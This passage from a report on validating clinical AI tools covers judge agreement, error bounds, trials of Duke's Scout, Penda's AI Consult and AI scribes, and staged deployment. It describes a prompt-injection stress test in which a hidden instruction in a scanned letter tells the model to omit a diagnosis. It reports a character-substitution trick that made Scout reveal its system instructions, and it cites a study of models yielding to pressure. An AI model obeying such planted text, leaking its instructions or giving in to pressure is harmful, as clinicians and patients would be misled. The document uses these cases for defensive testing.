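For this judge, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. A second judge flags ten drafts and is right about five of them. It also agrees with the clinicians on 90 drafts, but chance agreement is now 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.44 (0.08 / 0.18). The second judge still misses half of the serious errors, and the team should report that figure next to kappa.

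A model judge can have a high kappa on the main question and still fail on a rarer one. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to pressure in simulated emergency consultations. A panel of three model judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on that question, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. The physicians labelled 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations as avoiding the issue, but the panel never used that label. Likewise, a judge that spots wrong doses very well may never report a missing follow-up appointment.

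Completeness seems hard for model judges in general to assess. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether they could tell complete answers from incomplete ones on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The judges scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Some appeared to reach 0.85 to 0.93, but only because a model had used the same scoring method to produce the "correct" labels. A hospital that lets one model write its reference answers and another grade against them risks the same circularity.

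Model judges may also overvalue long or plausible-sounding answers, according to *CardioBench* (2026), a set of cardiology tests. McKinney and colleagues add that models can strongly favor output from their own family, so the judge should come from a different developer than the tool's model. They also recommend measuring how well clinicians agree with one another, as a baseline. This agreement can be low, and in the MedHELM study it was 0.43. The study's three-model jury agreed with clinicians slightly better, at 0.47, but a simple measure of text similarity reached 0.44.

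At the invented hospital, clinicians and the judge both score all 300 cases for the gate, so the hospital can see directly which errors the judge misses. If the judge does well enough, the hospital can use it for later retests, with clinicians reading everything it flags and a random sample of the rest.

### What 300 clean summaries can prove

Even if the clinicians find no serious error in any of the 300 drafts, the true rate could still be above zero. The question is how high it could be before finding none in 300 drafts becomes implausible.

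If a fraction p of all drafts contains a serious error, the chance that one draft is clean is 1 − p. The chance that n independent drafts are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

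If 300 drafts contain no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 3/300, or 1%. At 20,000 discharges a year, that could still mean as many as 200 serious errors annually. One serious error among the 300 drafts would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The hospital would need 3,000 drafts with no serious errors to lower the bound to one in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the bound for a test of 300 cases that finds no serious errors becomes 1.25%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases tested. The hospital added long stays and complicated medication changes to its test set, so it should report results for the random sample and the added cases separately.

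Claims from the same summary are not independent, so they should not be counted as separate tests. If the software fetches the wrong admission, nearly every claim in that draft will be wrong, and if it fetches the right one, most will be right. At 20 claims per draft, the test contains 6,000 claims, and counting each one separately would give a much more impressive 3/6,000, or 0.05%, but would overstate the evidence. In the extreme case, where all 20 claims in a draft are right or wrong together, 6,000 claims contain no more information than 300 summaries.

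Real drafts fall somewhere in between. Statisticians divide the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims per summary and r is the correlation between them. With 20 claims per summary and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so the 6,000 claims provide about as much information as 900 independent ones. The same problem arises with several admissions of one patient, or several drafts of one admission. It is safest to count each patient once when calculating the bound.

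### Stress and misuse tests

The reference set contains past discharges, so it may include few of the situations most likely to cause trouble. Stress tests create those situations on purpose. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts the risks into six categories and matches each to a type of test. Applied to the discharge tool, they might look like this:

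| Risk | Invented test |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Give the tool two notes that disagree about a dose, and check that the draft points out the conflict |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Use a record in which nobody has decided whether to restart a blood thinner, and check that the draft leaves the decision open |
| Privacy and security | File another patient's letter in the record, and check that none of its details reach the draft |
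| Bias | Change only the patient's stated ethnicity or first language, and compare the drafts |
| Instability | Draft the same summary five times, and repeat after any change to the model or prompt |
| Misuse and attack | Hide an instruction in a scanned letter telling the model to leave out a diagnosis |

Repeated runs matter because the same input can produce different drafts. A case that goes wrong one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row.

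Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend testing common misuse as well as the intended use. Doctors at the invented hospital might press the button halfway through a stay to get a quick handover note, and the draft could then describe a discharge plan that doesn't exist. If testing shows this happens, the software should hide the button until a doctor has ordered the discharge.

Determined stress testing will nearly always find failures. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used software to repeatedly alter exam questions that models had answered correctly, and 94% of the correct answers became wrong. This is not an everyday error rate, because the software was searching for failures and the models are now old. Likewise, the hospital's own stress tests identify faults to fix, but the random sample of ordinary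 discharges is used to estimate how often the tool fails.

### Tests in groups of patients

A model can perform well on average but poorly for some groups of patients. Of the 78 studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed, only 23% reported any analysis of bias. McKinney and colleagues recommend choosing which groups to analyse before the test begins, typically by age, sex, race and ethnicity. For a discharge tool, the hospital should also analyse results for patients who needed an interpreter and those who moved between wards.

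Small groups give weak evidence. If 30 of the 300 patients needed an interpreter and none of their drafts has a serious error, the true error rate for that group could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. The hospital can add cases from groups it has particular reason to worry about. Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With 12 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one group looks different by luck alone, so the team should retest a surprising result on new cases before acting on it.

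The stress test for bias changes one detail in an otherwise identical record to see whether the model reacts to it, so it can't detect differences in how staff write records for different groups of patients. If staff write shorter notes about patients they struggle to talk to, those patients will get poorer summaries even from a model that ignores language and ethnicity. Finding this problem requires comparing real patients' summaries across groups.

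### Silent running

Every test so far has used records that the team selected and prepared. Next, the invented hospital runs the tool silently on live records for four weeks, producing about 1,500 hidden drafts. The tool has no button yet, so it starts a draft whenever a doctor opens a blank discharge summary.

Timing is a large part of the test because a doctor who starts the summary at eleven in the morning may do so before the pharmacist has finished the medication list. The team tried to reproduce the record at that moment in the prepared cases, but had to reconstruct it afterwards. Silent running also reveals late laboratory feeds, slow responses at busy hours, wards whose notes the software can't read, and the tool's cost at full volume.

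Clinicians then score drafts from consecutive discharges, so that nobody can pick the easy ones, and compare the drafts with the summaries the doctors wrote. If the error rate is much higher than on the reference set, the reference cases were probably too clean, and the team has to find out why the rates differ before going further.

Reviewers may find that a signed summary left out a drug change that the hidden draft included. The hospital needs a rule for this before validation starts. The reviewer should tell the ward at once, and the team should record that the tool was no longer silent for that patient.

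Silent running can't show how doctors would react to the drafts, because they never see them. A tired doctor might correct "five days" of ceftriaxone to three, or might miss the error and sign the draft. Doctors might also write shorter notes once they know software will compile the summary, which would give the tool less information than it had in any of these tests.

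## Pilots and trials with clinicians

Silent running ends when a doctor first sees a draft for a patient they are treating. From then on, the result depends on the doctor as well as the software. Only live use can show how much time the tool saves, which errors doctors catch, whether they come to rely on it too much, which decisions they change because of it, and what happens to patients.

### Measuring what clinicians do with the output

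The invented hospital's software stores both the draft and the signed summary, so a reviewer can compare both with the record. Suppose 100 drafts contain 20 errors and the doctors correct 14. Their catch rate is 70%, and six errors reach the family doctor. If the catch rate drops to 50% in the third month while the drafts are as accurate as before, the doctors are probably reading less carefully. The share of drafts signed without changes is a poor substitute for the catch rate, because some of those drafts needed no changes.

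To find out whether advice changes decisions, the team needs to know what the clinician would have done without it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan before they saw the model's feedback, and could then revise it. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and judged both plans without knowing which was which. However, having to write a plan first may make people think harder than they usually would.

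### Four study designs

| Design | How it works | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility pilot | A small group uses the tool for a few weeks | Whether the tool fits into the work and whether people keep using it | Too small, and its users too keen, to measure benefits or rare harms |
| Before-and-after comparison | The team compares the same staff before and after they get the tool | Whether something changed | Other changes over the same period look like effects of the tool |
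| Crossover trial | Each participant works both with and without the tool, in random order | The effect on short tasks, with few participants | Learning in the first half can affect the second, and lasting effects don't show |
| Cluster-randomised trial | Chance decides which clinicians, wards or clinics get the tool | The effect on care and on patients in ordinary use | Needs many clinicians and patients |

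Stanford's discharge-summary pilot and the first month at the Belgian hospital both tested feasibility. One published framework arranges steps like these into four phases modelled on drug trials.

Cluster trials randomise clinicians rather than patients because a doctor who learns something from the tool with one patient will still know it when seeing the next. These trials need more patients, because one doctor's patients tend to have similar results. The planners of a Kenyan trial described below assumed that this would increase the number needed by half, so their target of 9,000 patients was equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones.

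### Duke's crossover trial of Scout

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports a crossover trial of Duke's record search and summary tool. Duke ran the trial from September to December 2025, before opening Scout to the whole health system. Senior physicians from seven specialties each wrote a realistic task, such as filling in a form for a cancer case conference, and chose ten patients' charts for it. The specialties were nephrology, transplant surgery, oncology, adult cardiology, paediatric cardiology, emergency medicine and psychiatry. The 20 participants did similar tasks in their normal work but didn't know these patients. Each completed five charts with Scout and five with the EHR alone, in random order.

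The average time per chart was 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6%. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of very slow cases, and the times include writing the prompt and waiting for the answer. The true saving on such tasks is probably between 31% and 44% (95% interval).

The physician who wrote each task scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing which method the participant had used. The trial tested whether work done with Scout was non-inferior, meaning no more than half a point worse, a margin set in advance. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (interval −0.20 to 0.61), so a loss of half a point is unlikely. Relevance was also non-inferior, and completeness was 0.84 points higher. But participants had been told to verify their work before submitting it, so the scores don't show how many errors Scout made or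 how many the participants caught.

Participants found the work less demanding with Scout but rated their own performance slightly lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that people are more confident in information they have found themselves.

The team also checked Scout's answers for five patients. A model judge split them into 187 claims and flagged 17 as unsupported, and people then checked all 187. They found that the record supported 11 of the flagged claims. Of the other six, two were true but lacked a proper citation, and four relied on outdated information or put symptoms in the wrong category. No claim was fabricated in the sense of having no related content in the chart, and Yeh and colleagues later cited this as a finding of the trial.

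If the 187 claims were independent, the true fabrication rate would be below about 1.6% by the rule of three. But the claims came from five outputs, with about 37 in each. With the correlation of 0.3 used in the earlier example, they carry as much information as 16 independent claims, which raises the upper bound to about 17%. Finding no fabrications in five outputs is also compatible with fabrications in up to 45% of all outputs, so the sample can't rule out a tool that invents something in one output out of ten.

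The structured tasks also leave out much of a clinician's daily work. Participants knew the researchers were timing them, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. A doctor who already knows the patient may save less time than a participant opening the chart for the first time. Gao and colleagues expect larger savings in practice because users also give Scout longer jobs, such as filling in large registry forms. Savings could be smaller on some tasks and larger on others. With two to six participants per specialty, the trial is too small to show which specialties Scout helps most.

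### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Each time the clinician finishes a key part of the record, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and then shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can ignore the advice.

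*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see what warnings those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the relative reduction in visits with an error, with 95% intervals. A negative number means an increase.

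| Type of error | First month | Main period, with active support |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, one visit in 14 avoided a treatment error, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from roughly 57% to 49%.

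During the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as the comparison group would have. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as champions, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their response to warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues credit this active support for much of the improvement. The support probably helped, but Penda had also rewritten the prompts, adjusted the warning thresholds and cut the response time to under three seconds during the first month, so the study can't separate the effect of the support from that of the changes to the tool.

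The physicians who rated errors saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients did not clearly benefit. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

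Two patients whose cases Penda reviewed died, one from each group. The tool generated red warnings for both, but the clinician in the comparison group could not see them. In the other case, the tool recommended oxygen for an infant, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the warning.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a cluster-randomised trial of nearly the same tool, with treatment failure among patients as the main measure. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without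 it.

After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The 196 failures were too few to settle whether the tool helped. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The planners designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic. Detecting a modest effect on rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, could require more than 100,000 patients.

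The trial did find better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28%. Ignoring good advice therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than following bad advice. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives for using the tool.

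Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who says AI Consult helped her make a diagnosis she would otherwise have missed, in a child who may need surgery. A tool can help a few patients a great deal without noticeably changing the failure rate among 9,000 patients.

### Trials of AI scribes

AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits, have also been tested in randomised trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at UCLA that assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual way of working. One product cut documentation time by 9.5%, but the other did not reduce it. Hospitals therefore can't assume that evidence for one scribe applies to another. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the results may not apply to other settings because the trial took place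 at one centre over a short period.

Another trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the tool, starting at a randomly assigned time. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and that work exhaustion also fell.

The largest of these studies was not randomised. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published in JAMA in 2026, followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. They compared the change among adopters with the change among nonadopters over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. The adjusted results per eight hours of scheduled patient care were:

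- total EHR time fell by 13.4 minutes (95% interval 9.1 to 17.7), or 3%
- documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes (13.7 to 18.3), or 10%
- EHR work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be chance (the interval runs from a fall of 6.8 to a rise of 0.5).

Adopters also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, which brought in an estimated $167 a month per clinician.

Adopters' total EHR time fell by about 35 minutes after their institution introduced scribes, but nonadopters' time also fell, by about ten minutes. Without this comparison group, the whole 35-minute reduction might have been attributed to the scribe. Further adjustment, including for each clinician's usual EHR time and for visit numbers, lowered the estimate to 13.4 minutes. Adopters at four of the five centres had chosen to use a scribe, however, and may have differed from their colleagues in ways the adjustment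 missed.

Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation time, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. Making everyone use it more might not save as much, since clinicians probably use a scribe most where it suits their work.

### Why users report larger savings than the logs show

In Stanford's discharge-summary pilot, physicians thought they saved more time than the logs showed. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compared perceived and logged time savings at the University of California, San Francisco. Of 252 physicians who answered a survey after adopting an AI scribe, 86.5% thought it reduced their documentation time. Their estimates of the time saved were not significantly associated with the change in their logged time. A physician whose logged time hadn't changed had a 31% predicted chance of reporting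 a significant decrease.

One explanation is that having a draft makes the work feel easier. The doctor no longer has to remember the whole conversation, and may experience that relief as saved time. Another is that clinicians use the saved time for other tasks. Rotenstein and colleagues found that total EHR time fell less than documentation time, and suggest that clinicians spend part of the difference checking notes, answering patients' messages and reviewing results.

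Time savings also varied between users. At San Francisco, most of the measured savings came from physicians who had previously been slow at documentation, as quick writers had little to gain. Prioritising slow writers would save more time per licence, but it could exclude people who value the scribe for other reasons. Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout found in earlier studies.

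### Trials of systems that keep changing

A conventional trial keeps the treatment the same throughout. If the treatment involves a language model, the results may be out of date when they appear. By the time Korom and colleagues published their study, OpenAI had released more capable models than the GPT-4o that Penda used. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Freezing the system can also leave known faults in place for months, and the developer may withdraw the model before the trial ends.

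A trial of a frozen model can still provide useful information about workflow after its error rates are out of date. For example, if clinicians ignore good warnings because the warnings arrive after the patient has gone to the pharmacy, a more accurate model won't help much.

Alternatively, a trial can permit updates. In the protocol, the team specifies in advance which parts may change and what score a new version must reach on the reference set before it is used in patients' care. The software records the version used for each patient. The comparison group continues throughout the trial, so the team can compare each version with usual care in the same weeks. The trial then estimates the combined effect of the tool and the hospital's process for updating it, which is closer to what the hospital will use after the trial.

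The objection is that nobody may be able to tell what caused the result. Suppose the discharge tool saves one minute per summary before an update and five minutes after it. The average saving of three minutes describes neither version, and the improvement might come from the new model, from practice or from extra training that began in the same month. Penda's first month shows how easily such changes coincide. Estimates for the separate versions are also less precise. If the update comes halfway through, the interval for each version is about 1.4 times as wide as the interval for the whole trial, and the interval for the difference between them is twice as wide.

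For the hypothetical hospital, a reasonable compromise is to allow routine updates only on two planned dates, with no new training or workflow changes in the same month. Urgent safety fixes can go in at any time, and the team records them. If the main question is whether one particular model is safe enough to use, the hospital should freeze the system and accept that its findings will become outdated.

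### Which risk levels warrant randomisation

For low-risk uses such as scheduling, a feasibility pilot and usage logs are enough, because staff can see most errors and correct them before a patient is harmed.

Moderate-risk tools, such as scribes and record summaries for clinicians, warrant a randomised trial when the decision to buy depends on a benefit that users tend to overestimate. The trial need not cost much, because few hospitals can train all their staff at once. Some staff have to wait anyway, so the hospital can run a stepped-wedge trial by drawing lots for the order of training.

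A high-risk tool should normally go through a randomised trial before general use, particularly if it influences treatment or its errors are hard for the next clinician to spot. The discharge tool meets the second condition, so the invented hospital randomises its doctors. It chooses as its main outcome the proportion of signed summaries that omit an essential fact. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 200 summaries in each group, or 300 with the Kenyan trial's allowance for clustering. Detecting a fall in readmissions from 15% to 14% would take about 20,000 discharges in each group, or two years of the hospital's work. The hospital still reviews every readmission linked to a faulty summary.

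Critical uses, such as prescribing without a clinician, need a randomised trial with independent safety monitoring before routine use. The main outcome has to be what happens to patients, not better notes or saved time, even if measuring it takes many hospitals and several years. This is because no clinician checks the output before it affects the patient.

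## Deployment: staged release, training and fallback

A trial shows how a tool works for the clinicians who took part. After general release, the tool will also be used by staff who never volunteered, on wards the project team hardly knows, and at night when nobody from the team is at work. Before general release, the hospital therefore has to check both the tool and the arrangements for supporting its use.

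### What must be ready before release

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires hospitals preparing to use AI scribes to appoint a clinical safety officer, assess data protection, train users and keep a hazard log, which lists the ways a product could harm patients and how the hospital reduces each risk. NHS England also limits pilots to four months, so a hospital can't avoid these duties by calling permanent use a pilot. The Digital Medicine Society's playbook, *Implementing AI in Healthcare*, adds a rollback procedure, thresholds for intervening, and on-call staff for the first few weeks.

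At the invented hospital, the discharge tool has to meet these conditions:

| What must be ready | What the team shows at the gate |
|---|---|
| Approvals | A signed decision that names the version, the wards and the excluded uses |
| Security review | Testers have tried to reach other patients' records, and the vendor has fixed what they found |
| Access rules | The button appears only for trained doctors on approved wards |
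| Training | Each user has corrected practice drafts that contain planted errors |
| Error reports | A link beside the draft sends it, with the version number, to a team that answers within one working day |
| Off switch | The head of general medicine, or a named deputy on nights and weekends, can hide the button within minutes |
| Fallback | Each ward has worked for a day without the tool |

The hospital should be able to switch the tool off without the vendor's help, either in a single ward or everywhere. Switching it off must preserve its logs and unsigned drafts, because staff will need them to find the patients affected.

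### Scout's release at Duke

Duke began giving people outside its randomised trial access to Scout on September 22, 2025, while the trial was still running. By the end of the year, the first group of 213 had run 6,641 tasks. Duke then added 110 people from psychiatry, cancer care, transplantation, cardiology, genetics and nephrology. But 867 people had used Scout by July 8, 2026, so more than half must have come from outside these groups. Yeh and colleagues attribute the growth from April onwards mainly to word of mouth, although each new user still had to give research consent and complete training. The researchers defined the stages of the rollout retrospectively, so the published timeline describes how access spread, not a plan Duke followed.

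Duke's information security office reviewed Scout from January to April 2026. Its testers tried to extract other patients' data and failed, and Microsoft's monitoring software detected their attempts to bypass the model's restrictions. The review still found four weaknesses, which the Scout team fixed before the wider release:

- The standalone version relied on the EHR to decide which patients a user could see, and did not check access to each record itself.
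- An unusual way of substituting characters in a prompt made the model reveal more of its system instructions than Duke intended.
- One access group had grown to more than 500 people, too many for the existing method of reviewing who should have access.
- Nobody could independently verify the audit logs, so the team began sending prompts and responses to a separate, protected logging system.

The access group became a problem only because Scout had grown, so an earlier review might have missed it. But the weakness in access checks was already in the standalone version, before Scout was integrated with the EHR. Other hospitals would do better to complete the security review before the tool has its first live user and repeat it before general release.

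Scout received security approval on April 3. Duke's compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms confirmed their approval on April 27. On July 9, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts belonging to physicians, residents, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and a few other groups. Duke did not include registered nurses, but those who already had access kept it. Over the next 29 days, 1,768 people used Scout for the first time, an average of 61 a day, compared with 2.9 a day before the launch. Of the 495 who started in launch week, 310 did so in the first two days, which is when a hospital needs the most support staff.

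Users had to complete an 11-minute course before they could get access through the EHR. The course had been available since May 1, but only 835 people, 10% of those eligible, had finished it by the day before launch. By August 6, 2,671 (32%) had finished it, and 78% of them had used Scout, typically within two days of finishing. Compulsory training evidently didn't prevent rapid adoption, and most people took the course when they were about to need it. The completion figures don't show whether they learned to check citations.

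Duke estimates that model fees were about $131,000 over the 11 months. The weekly cost was $4,025 just before launch week and peaked at $11,926 in late July. The number of users did not predict spending well. In one week in June, tasks rose by 55% while active users rose by only 9%, and the most intensive fifth of users accounted for about 60% of the cost.

The median cost per task fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August, partly because users searched shorter periods of the record after Duke removed the shortcut for searching a patient's whole history. Users can still search the whole history by entering the dates themselves. A full year at the peak weekly rate would cost about $620,000 at the prices Duke used in its estimates, but the models have since become more than 70% cheaper, which would bring the annual cost below $190,000. Neither amount includes staff, support or other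 computing costs.

### Two defects found during the release

In April 2026, clinicians testing a Scout prompt for discharge summaries noticed wrong medication doses. The model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them together. For example, it could turn "increased metoprolol from 25 mg to 50 mg" into a dose of 75 mg. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write about medication could spot the mistake.

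The team changed the prompt so that it told the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses. It made this correction first in the prompt under test, then in the saved version, and finally, by June, in Scout's system prompt, which applies to everyone. Duke had not yet put the discharge prompt into clinical use, and no affected output entered a patient's chart. However, people already using Scout for other tasks got the safeguard last. When a fault could affect other prompts, it makes sense to correct the system prompt first. Since a model might not follow an instruction, software should also compare the doses in the draft with the medication orders.

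The team found the second defect during testing in May. Scout uses a separate search process to collect evidence before it writes an answer. That process could start to return evidence and then fail, leaving Scout with none. Scout checked for evidence only once, after the search process had finished its turn, and could miss this failure. In principle, it could then have written an answer with no support from the record, which its citations are meant to prevent.

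The team moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer, so that it runs even if something has gone wrong earlier. Before each new version goes live, two regression tests (earlier tests rerun after a change) now confirm that Scout can't answer without evidence. A partial failure is harder to catch, because if the search stops after returning three of ten relevant notes, Scout still has something to cite and could presumably pass the check.

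The retrieval fault was discovered eight months after the first users got access, when the trial had already ended. The trial checked five outputs in detail, so it was unlikely to catch such a rare failure. The two defects also needed different testers, because a software test could easily have missed the wrong doses and a clinician reading Scout's answers could not have seen the gap in the evidence check.

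The retrieval fault also led Duke to change how users report problems. Previously, users could send feedback through the application, email or a Microsoft Teams channel, but as use grew, the team couldn't sort these reports quickly enough. Users now fill in a structured form inside Scout that alerts the technical team directly.

### Duke's four levels for shared prompts

Users can save a Scout prompt as a SmartTask and reuse it with other patients. A badly worded prompt can then repeat the same error in many records, so Duke requires more evidence as more people use it:

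| Level | Users | Evidence required | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every output | The user |
| Trial | About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patient cases | Local team |
| Limited launch | About 6 to 20 | At least 30 runs scored for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety; teaching material | Local team, with central review |
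| Duke Approved | Everyone eligible for that use | Continuing automated fact-checks, consistency checks across cases and audits by a model judge | Central governance |

With five cases, the trial level requires a perfect result, because four successes would be only 80%. But a perfect result in five cases is weak evidence. If a prompt's true success rate is p, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound:

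p⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.55

A prompt that fails almost half the time could pass all five test cases. This failure rate is based on the same reasoning as the rule of three, but it is calculated exactly because five cases are too few for the approximation. If Duke's users tested 100 prompts that each worked 70% of the time, about 17 would succeed in all five cases.

Thirty runs give much better evidence. If all 30 succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is about 90%. If 26 succeed (87%), it is about 72%. These figures assume that each run uses a different patient, because repeated runs on one chart would provide less evidence.

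The five-case test can still help reject obviously bad prompts, as long as a handful of users keep checking every output. A greater weakness is that the levels depend mainly on the number of users. One doctor's prompt for adjusting insulin could do more harm than a whole department's prompt for listing appointments. A hospital that adopts Duke's levels should therefore also require more evidence for higher risk tiers.

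Yeh and colleagues describe the thresholds as pragmatic and say that nobody has independently validated them. Their study also did not test whether any of the requirements reduced errors or improved patients' outcomes. By the end of the study, users had run 752 SmartTasks 15,322 times, but only two had completed approval for the whole health system. The framework had only recently started, so the other 750 had not necessarily failed.

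Most use of Scout falls outside these levels. SmartTasks accounted for 19% of all tasks, and another 27% came from prompts that people reused for several patients without saving them to the library. Duke chose not to restrict who can write prompts, because restrictions had led people to keep prompts in personal documents that nobody oversaw. It logs every use, so the team can find the users affected when a prompt turns out to be faulty. This is sensible for a search tool that doesn't recommend treatment, but the logs help only after someone notices an error.

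### Vanderbilt's simultaneous launch

On January 15, 2025, Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to an AI scribe at once. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, explain that a phased release would have been easier to support but risked losing momentum. Vanderbilt's licence also covered everyone at no extra cost per user. The launch followed an eight-month pilot that grew from ten clinicians to about 90.

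Training was optional. Clinicians could watch a video and read instructions on a website, and only 25 people in total attended the 15 live online sessions. By the end of March, 1,223 clinicians had used the scribe, and it had contributed to 20% of visit notes. The help desk received 34 related tickets, and Vanderbilt identified no safety events.

This is good evidence that the support staff could cope, but weaker evidence that the notes were safe. Vanderbilt did not measure the quality of the notes, and some users said in a survey that drafts contained inaccurate information. Unnoticed errors would not have led to tickets or incident reports.

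Cleveland Clinic released a different scribe to more than 4,000 clinicians in waves over four months. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), written jointly with the vendor, reports that the first groups were pilot participants, followed by a large wave of mainly primary care clinicians. Complex specialties came last because the vendor was still improving the model for them. Clinicians had to complete training before they got access, and they could ask questions in a live chat staffed day and night.

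That support service received more than 900 inquiries, or roughly 20 per 100 clinicians, compared with about three tickets per 100 users at Vanderbilt. Many of Cleveland's inquiries were requests for templates, so the figures don't show which scribe caused more trouble, but they suggest that the number of reports depends partly on how easy it is to ask for help. Cleveland's contract also set targets for how many clinicians the vendor had to bring on in each wave. Such targets encourage speed, and a hospital could balance them by requiring an audit of the notes.

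A simultaneous launch makes sense for a narrow tool that typical users have already piloted, when the hospital can support everyone at once and switch the tool off quickly. Scribes also suit this approach because the clinician was present at the visit and can check much of the note from memory. A staged release is safer when users may ask anything, workflows differ between wards, or the reader can't easily spot an error. It also helps when usage and its cost are unknown.

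The size of each stage should depend on how many outputs the team needs to see. By the rule of three, a fault that affects one draft in 1,000 is likely to appear in a stage of 3,000 drafts, although someone still has to notice it. At the invented hospital, wards that handle half of the 20,000 annual discharges would take about 16 weeks to produce 3,000 drafts. A two-week stage could reveal problems with access or training, but would produce too few drafts to detect rare errors reliably.

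### Clinician review as a safeguard

In both kinds of release, clinicians are expected to catch errors that testing missed. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology, cites a study in which clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, errors in a fluent draft may be harder to spot than misheard words.

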